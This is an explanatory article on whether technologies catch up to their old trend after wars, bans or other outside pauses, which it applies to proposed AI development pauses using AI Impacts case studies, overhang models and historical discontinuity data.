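# Catch-up growth after outside pauses in technology: when held-back progress produces jumps

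## What counts as a pause, catch-up growth and a discontinuity

Catch-up growth is the fast progress that a technology may make after something outside it has held it back. A war, a treaty or a law can stop people from improving a technology while the materials, machines and components behind it keep getting better. When the obstacle is gone, the technology may jump to the level it would have reached without the pause, recover part of the lost progress, continue at its old speed from a lower level, or restart more slowly than before. People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have examined which of these usually happens in the history of technology, because a temporary halt to AI development is one of the policies under discussion.

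Suppose a policy banned all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then ended completely. Chipmakers would have kept improving their products during the ban, so developers could then train new systems with far more computing power than anyone had used before it. AI capabilities might shoot up until they returned to their earlier trend. Jeffrey Heninger described this scenario in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to past technologies for clues about AI.

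If AI returned to its old trend one year after a five-year ban ended, six years' worth of new capabilities would arrive in twelve months. Safety researchers would have much less time to work with each generation of models before the next one replaced it, and the public would have less time to adjust. Society might lag behind for some time afterwards. Steady growth over the same six years could therefore be safer than a pause and a surge, even though both end with the same capabilities. This argument assumes the surge would happen, which Heninger thought unlikely after searching historical data.

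### Pauses, inputs and overhang

An exogenous pause is a stop in a technology's progress with an outside cause, such as when a war diverts factories to other uses or a legislature forbids the work. An endogenous pause comes from technical difficulties in the technology itself, such as when engineers have exhausted one design and not yet found the next. The two can look identical on a graph, with a rising line that goes flat and then climbs steeply, so only the history can distinguish them. A steep climb after an endogenous pause may simply mean that the engineers solved their problem, so it is weak evidence about what would follow a ban.

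An input is something that a technology depends on and that can improve separately, such as engines for cars, steel for large structures or chips for AI. A technology can progress through better design or better inputs. In AI, these are called algorithmic progress (better methods for building and training systems) and hardware progress. Heninger deliberately uses "input" loosely and also counts a society's general industrial capacity. By that definition, almost any technology that stops for a decade or two has better inputs when it restarts, so more historical cases qualify, but the comparison with chips is looser.

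Overhang is the gap between what a technology does during a pause and what it could do with existing inputs if the pause ended. This gap equals the distance to the old trend only if everything that would have driven progress kept improving during the pause. Heninger equates the two in his sketch of the five-year ban. But suppose that building a very large AI model takes lessons from building a fairly large one, as well as better chips. At the end of the ban, the chips would be ready but the lessons would be missing, so the overhang would be smaller than the distance to the trend. The chips might fall short too, because AI developers are among the main buyers of advanced processors and a ban would remove some of the demand that pays for improving them.

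Catch-up growth, in the strict sense, is growth after a pause that is faster than growth before the pause and closes some or all of the gap to the old trend. Growth that resumes no faster than before does not qualify, even if it looks dramatic after years without growth.

### Four paths after a pause

Outcomes after a pause can differ widely. Suppose a five-year ban stops progress in a technology that scores 100 on some measure and has been gaining 10 points a year. Without the ban, it would have reached 150 in year 5 and 200 in year 10.

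| Path | Growth in the five years after the ban | Score in year 10 | Years behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return to trend | 20 points a year, or a leap of 50 and then 10 a year | 200 | 0 |
| Partial return | 15 points a year | 175 | 2.5 |
| Old rate from a lower level | 10 points a year | 150 | 5 |
| Slower restart | 5 points a year | 125 | 7.5 |

If a technology fully returns to its old trend after a ban, the ban has no lasting effect on the technology's level. The same progress happens in fewer years or, in the most extreme case, in a single jump on the day the ban ends. If the return is only partial, the technology also grows fast for a period, but it then follows a line parallel to the old trend and below it, so part of the delay is permanent.

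If the technology resumes at its old rate after a five-year ban, every later advance arrives five years later than it would have without the ban, and people have no less time with each level of capability before the next one arrives. This is close to the ideal result for someone who wants more time to prepare, but a loss of five years for someone who wants the technology's benefits.

In a slower restart, the gap keeps widening after the ban ends. Staff may have moved to other fields, investors may have lost interest, or the authorities may have replaced the ban with lasting restrictions. Heninger thought that if a ban on AI ended at all, progress would be more likely to resume at the old rate or a slower one than to catch up quickly.

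Sorting a real case into one of these four categories requires a clear trend before the pause and enough years of data after it. A burst of growth in the first two years may lead to a full or partial return to the earlier trend, or it may fade.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a collection of case studies, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came, which makes it easier to compare jumps in different units, such as miles per hour, tons of shipping and chess ratings.

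AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. The researcher works out the average yearly gain up to the last datapoint, divides the new gain by it, and subtracts the years that have actually passed:

*size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed*

Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units at the last datapoint, five years ago. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a measure that grows by a steady percentage, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. If such a measure used to double every two years and has just risen 32-fold, it has made five doublings, or ten years of progress.

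The group ignores jumps of less than ten years, calls those of ten to a hundred years moderate, and calls bigger ones large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on which curve the researcher fits to past progress. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, was far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to Royal Navy warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster.

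Because the final step subtracts the elapsed years, AI Impacts does not count a discontinuity when a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once. In the made-up case above, a leap from 100 to 150 on the day the ban ends is five years of progress in five years, so its size is zero. A leap to only 130 has a size of minus two. A list of discontinuities can therefore leave out complete catch-up, the outcome that worries people about an AI pause, and would include only technologies that overshot their old trend.

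Measurement frequency also affects the result. If the series had an entry for every year, including flat years, the last datapoint before the leap to 150 would be one year old. The leap would then measure four years if the researcher still used the pre-ban trend, which is below the ten-year threshold.

A change in the rate of growth is the better sign to look for. Land speed records illustrate the difference. Relative to a single straight line through all the records, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years. Yet around the arrival of the first jet-propelled car in the 1960s, progress went from 1.8 miles per hour per year to 164. (The group did find four discontinuities, of 12 to 25 years, when it divided the records into several separate trends.)

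### Pauses in research, in production and in records

The word "pause" covers three different events, and evidence about one of them does not transfer automatically to another.

A pause in research stops people from finding out new things. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after the Asilomar Conference the following year. Until then, the experiments stopped, and scientists could not learn what can only be learned in the laboratory.

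A pause in production or use stops people from making or using something they already know how to make. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, outlawed the alcohol trade. Distillers and brewers in other countries carried on, so the technology did not halt worldwide, and American industry in general became more efficient. Such a pause puts factories, suppliers and experienced workers at risk, and the natural measures of recovery are cost and output.

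A record can stall while the underlying technology keeps improving. The land speed record did not change from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other uses, but engineers kept improving engines throughout and developed the jet engine in those years. Few people build record-breaking cars, so a stalled record may mean only that hardly anyone was trying to break it, and is poor evidence that the technology had stopped improving.

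The five-year AI ban in Heninger's scenario is a pause in research and development. It still allows people to run existing models, so companies could keep operating them and learning from their use. In that respect it resembles the 1974 halt more than Prohibition. A stricter ban that also switched off existing systems would pause production too, and histories of closed factories and scattered workforces would then be more directly relevant.

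### Two meanings of "hardware overhang"

Much of the AI debate uses the phrase "hardware overhang", or "compute overhang", whose meaning has changed over time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to discuss how quickly machines might move from human-level ability to something far beyond it, but it was already in circulation by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008) described a kind of overhang that exists because "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory". Processors then ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron sends perhaps a hundred signals a second, but nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. Yudkowsky expected that getting the theory right could produce a sudden jolt.

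Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which draws on a talk he and Carl Shulman had given the day before, argues that a late breakthrough in AI would be sharper than an early one. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will arrive as soon as some project has just enough computing power to run it. Little will be left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips will keep improving long after they are good enough. When someone finds the right program, there will already be enough hardware to run many copies of it, or to run it much faster. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing chip improvement as a possible precaution, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

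Later definitions kept to this sense. *Why we need friendly AI*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom (2014), called it "computing overhang", and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) described computing hardware that people could divert to powerful AI systems as soon as the software existed. In chess, for example, *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern program Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer, plays at the level the supercomputer Deep Blue needed to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Personal computers were therefore powerful enough for play of that strength three years before the match, but lacked the software.

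In the newer sense of "overhang", developers already know how to use more computing power but something prevents them. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo compute overhang* reports that researchers were using several incompatible definitions. If the field had to choose one, Stein-Perlman favoured defining an overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, the computations that produce new models. A legal cap on training runs would create this kind of overhang, because developers could scale up quickly once the cap was lifted.

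The older meaning of "overhang" describes an endogenous pause. Software lags behind chips because it is hard to invent, and the pause ends when someone makes a discovery. In the newer meaning, a policy causes the overhang and a change of policy ends it. The chess result supports the older idea because it shows how much a better program can improve the performance of old machines. It is not evidence about whether developers would return to their old trend after a ban.

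## Models of progress after a pause ends

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman compared two simple models of what follows a pause in AI development. In one, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, and developers catch up with it after the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so the pause only delays it. He thought the truth was "somewhere in the middle" but did not know where.

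Which model of progress is right also matters for a company that pauses alone. Suppose the leading AI company is a year ahead of its nearest rival and stops training larger models for a year, and the rival draws level. If progress returns to an underlying curve, the leader can regain its advantage soon after it resumes. If progress only continues from where it stopped, the leader loses its whole lead.

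### Learning and feedback

Stein-Perlman doubted a full return partly because developers learn from their own work. He argued that a training run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations would go better if the same company had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. He did not know how much better, and suggested asking how much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same computing power. If it would have been only slightly weaker, progress comes mostly from computing power, and a company could make up for lost years by buying more of it. If it would have been far weaker, developers also depend on methods worked out in the years between, partly by building smaller models.

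AI progress also affects its own inputs. AI tools can speed up research, and sales of AI products help pay for the next round of chips. The promise of greater capabilities attracts investors and researchers, and conversations with users provide training data. A pause weakens all of these, so the underlying curve would rise more slowly. Stein-Perlman mentioned that progress can also slow itself, because frightening capabilities may lead companies or governments to hold development back. He judged that the feedback speeds up progress on balance, which makes a full return to the old trend even less realistic.

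The damage depends on what the pause forbids. If companies must stop releasing models but may still train them, they keep learning how to build more powerful ones, although they lose revenue and user data.

A cap on the size of training runs might also speed up the discovery of efficient methods, because researchers who cannot train larger models might put more effort into finding them. Stein-Perlman doubted that researchers switch so easily between the two kinds of work. He did not think that a lack of funds was holding back work on methods, and saw no reason why companies would have neglected gains they were free to make. Some methods become worthwhile only in very large models, so a cap could delay their discovery.

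### Progress over time and progress through production

Research on manufacturing costs has long had a version of this disagreement. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, note that people often interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, with knowledge that accumulates "without loss".

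Suppose a product costs $100 to make when a government bans its production for four years. Before the ban, cumulative production doubled every two years, and each doubling cut the cost by 20%. A law in which cost depends on the date and one in which it depends on cumulative production fit this history equally well, since both have the cost falling by 20% every two years. Under the first law, the first units after the ban cost $64, as they would have without it, while under the second they still cost $100, because nobody made any during the ban.

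Producers can still catch up under Wright's law, but only if they produce more than they would by resuming at their old output and growth rate. If they restart at the annual output they had reached before the ban and expand at their old rate, they stay four years behind. Restarting at twice that output, with the same growth rate, shortens the next doubling of cumulative production from 24 months to about 14 and recovers some of the lost time.

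Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They made forecasts from past dates using only the data available up to then, and compared them with later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Sahal had earlier explained how this could happen. When production grows by a steady percentage, cumulative production rises in step with time, so researchers cannot tell from the data which one drives the fall in cost. Production of almost all the technologies grew in roughly this way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

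A long ban would make the two laws' predictions diverge, but annual production rarely fell by much in the data of Nagy and colleagues. Both laws were accurate in periods of nearly uninterrupted growth, so this is weak evidence of how well they would predict the effects of a ban.

According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a steady fall in cost over time captures scientific advances and spillovers from other technologies, but also growth in the scale of production. The trend therefore does not prove that progress comes from outside. Science and spillovers could continue during a ban on one product, while its production could not grow. The same paper cites a finding that experience and a time trend contributed about equally to the falling cost of military products in the Second World War. A useful model therefore needs to allow for both effects.

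Forecasters also model ordinary disturbances, such as a rise in the price of materials, in two ways. In a trend-stationary model, each year's cost is the trend line plus a temporary disturbance, so costs return to the line. In a random walk with drift, each year's cost is last year's cost plus an average change and a new disturbance, so the effect of every disturbance lasts. For example, solar power costs had recently risen when Nagy and colleagues extended a trend line fitted to data up to 2009, and they forecast a sharp drop back to the line the next year. A random walk forecast would have started from the higher cost.

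Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the random walk to 53 technologies and found that it gave more accurate forecasts on average. This mildly supports the idea that a pause is a pure delay, since it suggests that technologies don't generally return to a fixed line. But most of the series were too short to test whether disturbances last in any single technology, and the study was not about pauses. A ban may also differ from an ordinary rise in cost, because inputs may improve for years during a ban without affecting the banned technology.

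### One model with both kinds of progress

A small model can include both of Stein-Perlman's cases. It is an original illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

*ln P = a ln K + b ln E*

P is the performance of the technology. K is an outside input, such as engines or chips, and E is own experience, the knowledge that people gain only by building and using the technology. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each of them matters. Because the equation uses natural logarithms (ln), the growth rates of the two parts simply add up. If K normally grows at rate *g* and E at rate *h*, performance grows at rate *r*:

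*r = ag + bh*

During a pause of T years, K grows at *f* times its usual rate. Own experience stops growing and may decay at rate *d*, as people forget skills or leave the field. Each year of the pause, the input adds *afg* to the performance that would be possible on reopening, and forgetting takes away *bd*. Dividing the total by a normal year's progress gives J, the jump available at the end, in years of earlier progress:

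*J = (afg − bd)T ÷ r*

J is the overhang in years. If all progress comes from an outside input that keeps growing at its full rate (*b* = 0 and *f* = 1), J equals T and the technology can return to its old trend. If all progress comes from experience with the technology and nobody forgets anything (*a* = 0 and *d* = 0), J is zero and the pause only delays progress.

J cannot exceed T unless the input grows faster during the pause than before it. When *f* is 1 or below, the input contributes at most *ag* a year. A normal year adds *ag* plus any gains from own experience, so a year of the pause cannot add more than a normal year, and forgetting only lowers the total. If a technology overshoots its old trend after an outside pause, either its input sped up (*f* above 1) or it had some other source of progress that the model leaves out. War can speed up the input when it stops civilian production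 but brings funding for intensive work on engines. A ban on AI would be more likely to lower *f*, because it would reduce the demand for chips.

Suppose K and E both normally grow by 20% a year and each has a weight of one half. Each then contributes 10 percentage points to a yearly growth of 20%, so half of all progress comes from outside. A ban stops the technology for five years, during which the outside input grows at 0.8 times its old rate. That input now contributes 8 points a year, or 40 points over the ban, which equals two years of progress at the old rate of 20 points a year. The technology can gain those two years at once when the ban ends, which leaves a lasting delay of three years.

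The results for other values, with the same five-year ban and half of progress from outside, are:

| Growth of the input during the ban | Own experience | Jump available at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old rate | Kept | 5 years | None |
| The old rate | Kept | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 times the old rate | Kept | 2 years | 3 years |
| 0.8 times the old rate | Shrinks by 8% a year | 1 year | 4 years |
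| 0.8 times the old rate | Shrinks by 16% a year | None | 5 years |
| No growth | Kept | None | 5 years |

In this example, the input has to grow twice as fast as before to make up for five years without new experience. If enough is forgotten, J becomes negative, and the technology restarts below the level where it stopped.

The lasting delay in the table holds only if growth returns to its old rate once developers have used the gap. If the restart is slower, *g* and *h* stay low and the delay keeps growing.

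The model can overstate the jump after a long pause because it assumes that a given percentage increase in the input is worth as much then as before the pause, even though developers have no experience of using so much. Stein-Perlman also described two extreme cases here. At one extreme, a company can turn money into computing power efficiently, and capabilities depend on computing power alone. At the other, extra spending on a training run much larger than any earlier one brings almost no benefit. He again expected the truth to lie between the two. The closer it is to the second extreme, the more the formula overstates the jump.

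### How quickly developers can use the gap

The same overhang can produce a sudden jump or years of slightly faster growth. If developers close a gap of *J* years over *n* years while also making normal progress, the technology advances at 1 + *J*/*n* times its old speed. Closing a two-year gap in one year therefore triples the speed, while closing it over four years raises the speed to 1.5 times the old rate.

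Four years after the ban, both paths have reached the same level, three years behind the old trend, so the permanent loss is identical.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* questions whether AI developers could use up a meaningful overhang quickly. One reason for doubt is construction time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, and gives a lead time of four to five years for Hyperion, a very large data centre that Meta is planning. Such delays matter only if the equipment does not yet exist. If companies kept installing chips during a ban to run their existing models, they could switch many of those chips to training much sooner.

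An outside input may also affect the speed of progress instead of its level. A better engine can improve a car immediately, while a better microscope helps biologists make discoveries faster. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) treats computing power like the microscope. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to research, and the total supply doubles every six months even while research is paused. After a 12-month pause, a developer has four times as much computing power as before and does research twice as fast. The level of technology doesn't jump when the pause ends, but it grows faster afterwards.

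Gan applied the model to a period that starts with AI able to automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A 12-month pause at the start delays its end by only 5.2 months, so after the pause the developer covers the same range of capabilities in about 11 months. By Gan's formula, the developer moves through the first milestones twice as fast as it would have without a pause, and through the last ones about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup comes from having more computing power when each milestone is reached later, so it shrinks as the delay falls from 12 months to 5.2.

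These figures are illustrative, and the assumptions that computing power grows at its full rate throughout the pause and that developers lose no skills both favour catch-up. If computing power also stood still, the same equations would give a delay of the full 12 months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses similar equations for two countries that agree to pause together, one of them six months behind the other. If the trailing country breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. The capability gap is the same on both dates, so a measure of current capabilities would not show that the leader's time to respond had halved.

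### Conditions for fast catch-up

Catch-up is large and fast only if outside inputs keep improving during the pause and progress depends little on experience with the technology itself. The limit must also end suddenly and completely, and people and money must be ready when it does.

A policy that slows the inputs to a technology weakens catch-up growth. Stein-Perlman noted that the overhang argument clearly does not apply to measures that raise the cost of computing power or slow the spread of ideas. The argument applies most directly to a cap on training runs, because the supply of chips can keep growing under the cap. He thought a good historical parallel would need an input like this, which developers had used in growing amounts until something outside the technology stopped them, and he doubted that such a case existed.

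Some technologies depend more than others on experience gained from developing them. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog expected many technologies to develop no overhang, because their progress is limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. AI might be different if its bottleneck is computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The comparison depends on how much AI research the pause allows. Developers could still experiment with smaller training runs under a cap on the largest ones, but a full ban on research would leave them only what other fields produce.

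The overhang also does no harm while the limit holds. Stein-Perlman thought an abrupt end to a cap on training runs was plausible but far from inevitable, and he listed several ways it could happen. The cap might expire on a set date without renewal, or end when some condition is met. A government might repeal it after a change of opinion or out of fear of a foreign rival, or a court might strike it down. Developers might also evade it, and enforcement gets harder as more people can afford a training run of a given size.

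Governments can influence how fast progress resumes by deciding in advance what follows the cap. Stein-Perlman suggested a ceiling that rises gradually, or a switch to safety audits of training runs. In the worked example, a ceiling that let developers close the two-year gap evenly over four years would limit progress to 1.5 times its old speed, even if they could otherwise triple it.

Finally, developers must want to use the gap and be able to pay for it. In Gan's model, a developer that starts a year late has enough extra computing power to follow the original schedule, exactly a year behind, with one eighth of its supply devoted to research instead of one half. It could use the rest for safety research or for serving customers. The 5.2-month delay occurs only if the developer again devotes half to research. After a long ban, it may also have to rebuild its research staff and persuade investors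 to return, which would take more than computing power.

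## Searches for catch-up growth in historical trend data

In a 2023 survey for AI Impacts, Heninger asked whether any past technology had made up the progress it lost during an outside pause. His short answer was "No", although he found one partial example.

### Heninger's method and result

Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own 21 case studies cover technologies that might have progressed in jumps, and most of them track only record performance.

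He looked for a line that rises steadily, goes flat, and then climbs steeply back to its old trend. When he found one, he researched its history. He counted a graph as an example of overhang only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the fast growth afterwards. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised, and checked whether they followed the same pattern.

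The graph of optical fibre capacity looked most like catch-up growth, but technical difficulties had caused its pause. Only the land speed record grew faster after an outside pause, and it stalled again before reaching its old trend. The other graphs looked even less like catch-up. Many had no clear trend to return to, and many had pauses followed by growth at a similar or slower rate. Jumps were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause.

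The pauses followed by similar or slower growth could be the most useful evidence in the survey, but Heninger did not report how many there were or what caused them. A dozen such pauses caused by wars or bans would be strong evidence against catch-up, but if nearly all of them came from technical difficulties, they would provide little evidence about what follows a ban.

### Prohibition and the missing prices

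US Prohibition was Heninger's only example of a ban that a government later reversed completely. Industrial methods in general kept improving during the ban, so the conditions seemed right for an overhang. If catch-up occurred, alcohol should have been much cheaper to make soon after 1933 than before 1920.

Heninger could not find the cost data needed to settle this. Before Prohibition, government officials asked wholesale suppliers what they paid for particular goods. Later figures are mostly for national spending on alcohol or total production, so they are hard to compare with the earlier prices. Several price and production series for ethyl alcohol cover the whole period, but Prohibition did not apply to it.

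Heninger instead used estimates of alcohol consumption by Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel (1991), which are lower after Prohibition than before it. He thought this did not suggest a large fall in costs immediately after the ban. But consumption also depends on taxes, incomes and habits, so it could have fallen even if production costs fell sharply. The ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people had less to spend, and thirteen years of Prohibition may have changed how much Americans drank.

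Even with good price data, Prohibition would be an imperfect test of what happens when production stops, because the pause was incomplete. Much of the drinking that Miron and Zwiebel estimated during the ban was illegal, so some Americans were still making alcohol or bringing it in.

### Why examples might be rare

Heninger offered three explanations for the shortage of examples, and called them more speculative than the survey itself.

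He argued that governments seldom end a ban completely. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is about to expire, and by then it is defending the status quo. The ban has also left the opposing industry with less money and influence. Laws that expire automatically are uncommon, and when a ban does end, some restrictions often remain, as they did after the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments.

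Heninger cited a preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) on policies that American states had decided by narrow referendum votes. The chance that such a policy was still in force fell to about 40% over a few decades, then stayed near that level even after a century. Many of these policies lasted a long time for ones that barely passed, but about 60% ended, so a government could well lift a ban on AI eventually.

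If governments rarely lift bans completely, as this explanation holds, history contains few cases in which catch-up could have happened. The lack of examples in the survey is then only weak evidence about how a technology grows once a ban is fully gone.

Heninger's second explanation was that a ban drives away money and people. New technologies are often unprofitable and depend on investors who hope for future success. Even a temporary ban damages those hopes, because investors may reasonably expect it to be extended. Venture capital might return quickly once the ban ends, but skilled workers would take longer, since some would have changed careers and students would have chosen other fields. The industry would therefore restart slowly even after a complete repeal. This explanation applies best to young industries, and less well to an established trade such as brewing, which had paying customers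 waiting when Prohibition ended in 1933.

His third explanation was that the makers of an input lose a customer during the ban, as chipmakers would if AI development stopped. But very fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engines could keep improving while nobody was breaking speed records. Heninger's only near-example therefore comes from a technology whose input the pause affected unusually little.

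### Large jumps and the pauses before them

AI Impacts compiled the 21 case studies to learn whether AI might advance suddenly. The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these came from trends too noisy or too short for a firm judgement. Ten events produced jumps of more than a hundred years of progress that were also clear departures from the earlier trend.

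*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the circumstances of each of the ten. Grace did not sort them by whether a pause had come first, but the accounts allow a rough check.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Thousands of years of very slow growth |
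| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 | Accelerating growth |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Message speed | 2,085 | Messages travelled by ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Message speed | 1,335 | Eight years without a working cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Wartime weapons development |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Wartime halt to the prize contest |
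| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | A new record two years earlier |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | Massive wartime research |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rapid progress in rockets |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | A surprising related discovery in 1986 |

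Only the flight of 1919 and the cable of 1866 followed anything like an outside pause. Most of the other jumps had no interruption that could explain them. For example, the record span of suspension bridges grew steadily from 1826 to 1929, by an average of 3.8 metres a year (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*). The George Washington Bridge then added more than 500 metres at once.

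The transatlantic flight looks at first like a good case of catch-up. In 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, offered £10,000 for the first flight across the Atlantic within 72 hours, but it suspended the contest when war broke out. Aircraft improved greatly during the war. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown won the prize in a bomber with extra fuel tanks in place of its bomb racks. They crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liners.

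The jump of 351 years in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* is relative to the speed of ships, and there was no earlier trend in transatlantic flights for aircraft to return to. Grace attributes the jump mainly to a threshold in range. Aircraft speeds had been rising faster than ship speeds for years, but this didn't affect the record until an aircraft could fly the whole distance. The record would have jumped whenever aircraft gained enough range, with or without a war. The First World War stopped the contest to fly the Atlantic but sped up the development of aircraft, so it may have made the first crossing happen earlier.

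The delay before the second telegraph cable was only partly an outside pause. The first cable failed within weeks, and the public lost confidence in the project. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind it, didn't raise enough money for another attempt until 1864, and the next cable broke at sea in 1865. Grace attributes most of the delay to lack of support. A US National Park Service page, *Did You Know?*, attributes it to the American Civil War and financial troubles. The war was an outside cause, but much of the financial trouble came from the first cable's failure.

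Inputs did improve during those eight years. William Thomson, a British engineer on the first cable, kept refining the design. A much larger ship, the *Great Eastern*, also became available and laid the new cable, which was about twice as heavy as the old one. Grace doubts that the project strictly needed so large a ship. In any case, the 1,335-year jump in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* cannot be a return to trend, because only one earlier cable had worked, and only briefly.

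Another possible case among the smaller jumps is the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, which jumped by 19 years' worth of progress in 1938 and 25 years' worth in 1945, on either side of the Second World War. AI Impacts did not investigate the causes of these smaller jumps. Aircraft development continued throughout the war, so the 1945 record does not show that a halted technology caught up.

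Most of the ten large jumps, then, had nothing to do with an outside pause. We can infer little from this about how often an outside pause leads to a jump, which is the more useful question for AI policy. To answer it, a researcher would have to start with a list of pauses and see what followed each one.

If a jump is catch-up growth, progress should slow once the technology reaches its old trend. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, record superconducting temperatures went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace called this pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, large jumps often mark the start of a faster trend, which is a different process from recovery after a pause.

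### How much a failed search can prove

The value of Heninger's negative result depends on how many outside pauses in his data were fully lifted. The only fully reversed ban he named was Prohibition, which lacked usable cost data. Nagy and colleagues found that annual production rarely fell by much for the 62 technologies they studied. If the Performance Curve Database is similar, most of its 135 entries never had a pause to recover from.

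A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each fully lifted pause has the same chance of leading to full catch-up, independently of the others, and a researcher would always recognise it. The chance of finding no examples would be:

| Fully lifted pauses in the data | If half lead to catch-up | If one in five does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

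Even several hundred graphs may contain only a handful of relevant cases. If half of all pauses ended in a full recovery, a researcher with three clear cases would still find no recoveries about one time in eight. Ten clear cases with no catch-up would make that recovery rate very hard to believe.

Heninger's search by shape could also miss partial catch-up. The partial return in the earlier made-up example recovers half of the lost ground, but on a noisy graph it would look like a slight bend, while a full return to trend in a single year would be far easier to see. Heninger did not insist on a perfect match, since he accepted the land speed record as a near-example although it fell short of the old trend. But he judged the graphs by eye and gave no numerical test for bends too slight to notice.

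Gaps in the data can also hide a pause and recovery or create a false jump. One AI Impacts series counts the books produced in Western Europe at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a ten-year pause and recovery would not show up. AI Impacts found no transatlantic speed records for the fifteen years before Concorde's in 1973, and warned that steady progress can look sudden when earlier records are missing. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) also carries a notice of uncorrected errors, though the group thinks its finding of no jumps probably stands.

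The choice of technologies is less of a problem for Heninger than for anyone estimating how common jumps are. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and 32% had at least one large and clear jump. The group treats this as a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* roughly estimates 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, and suggests that even this may be too high. A collection rich in jumps should have made dramatic catch-up easier to find. But AI Impacts did not select for technologies that a war or a ban had stopped, so the collection may still contain few relevant cases.

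### Objections from readers

Some readers thought Heninger's examples contradicted his answer. One thought they were all good examples of overhang and could not see how he had concluded the opposite. Heninger replied that they resembled overhang but differed from it in important ways, and that he had left out the hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like it. Another reader asked why the summary was simply "No" when the land speed record seemed to fit, and would have preferred a summary that gave the number of cases examined and said that none matched and one barely matched. That would have been more accurate, especially if it had also given the number of outside pauses.

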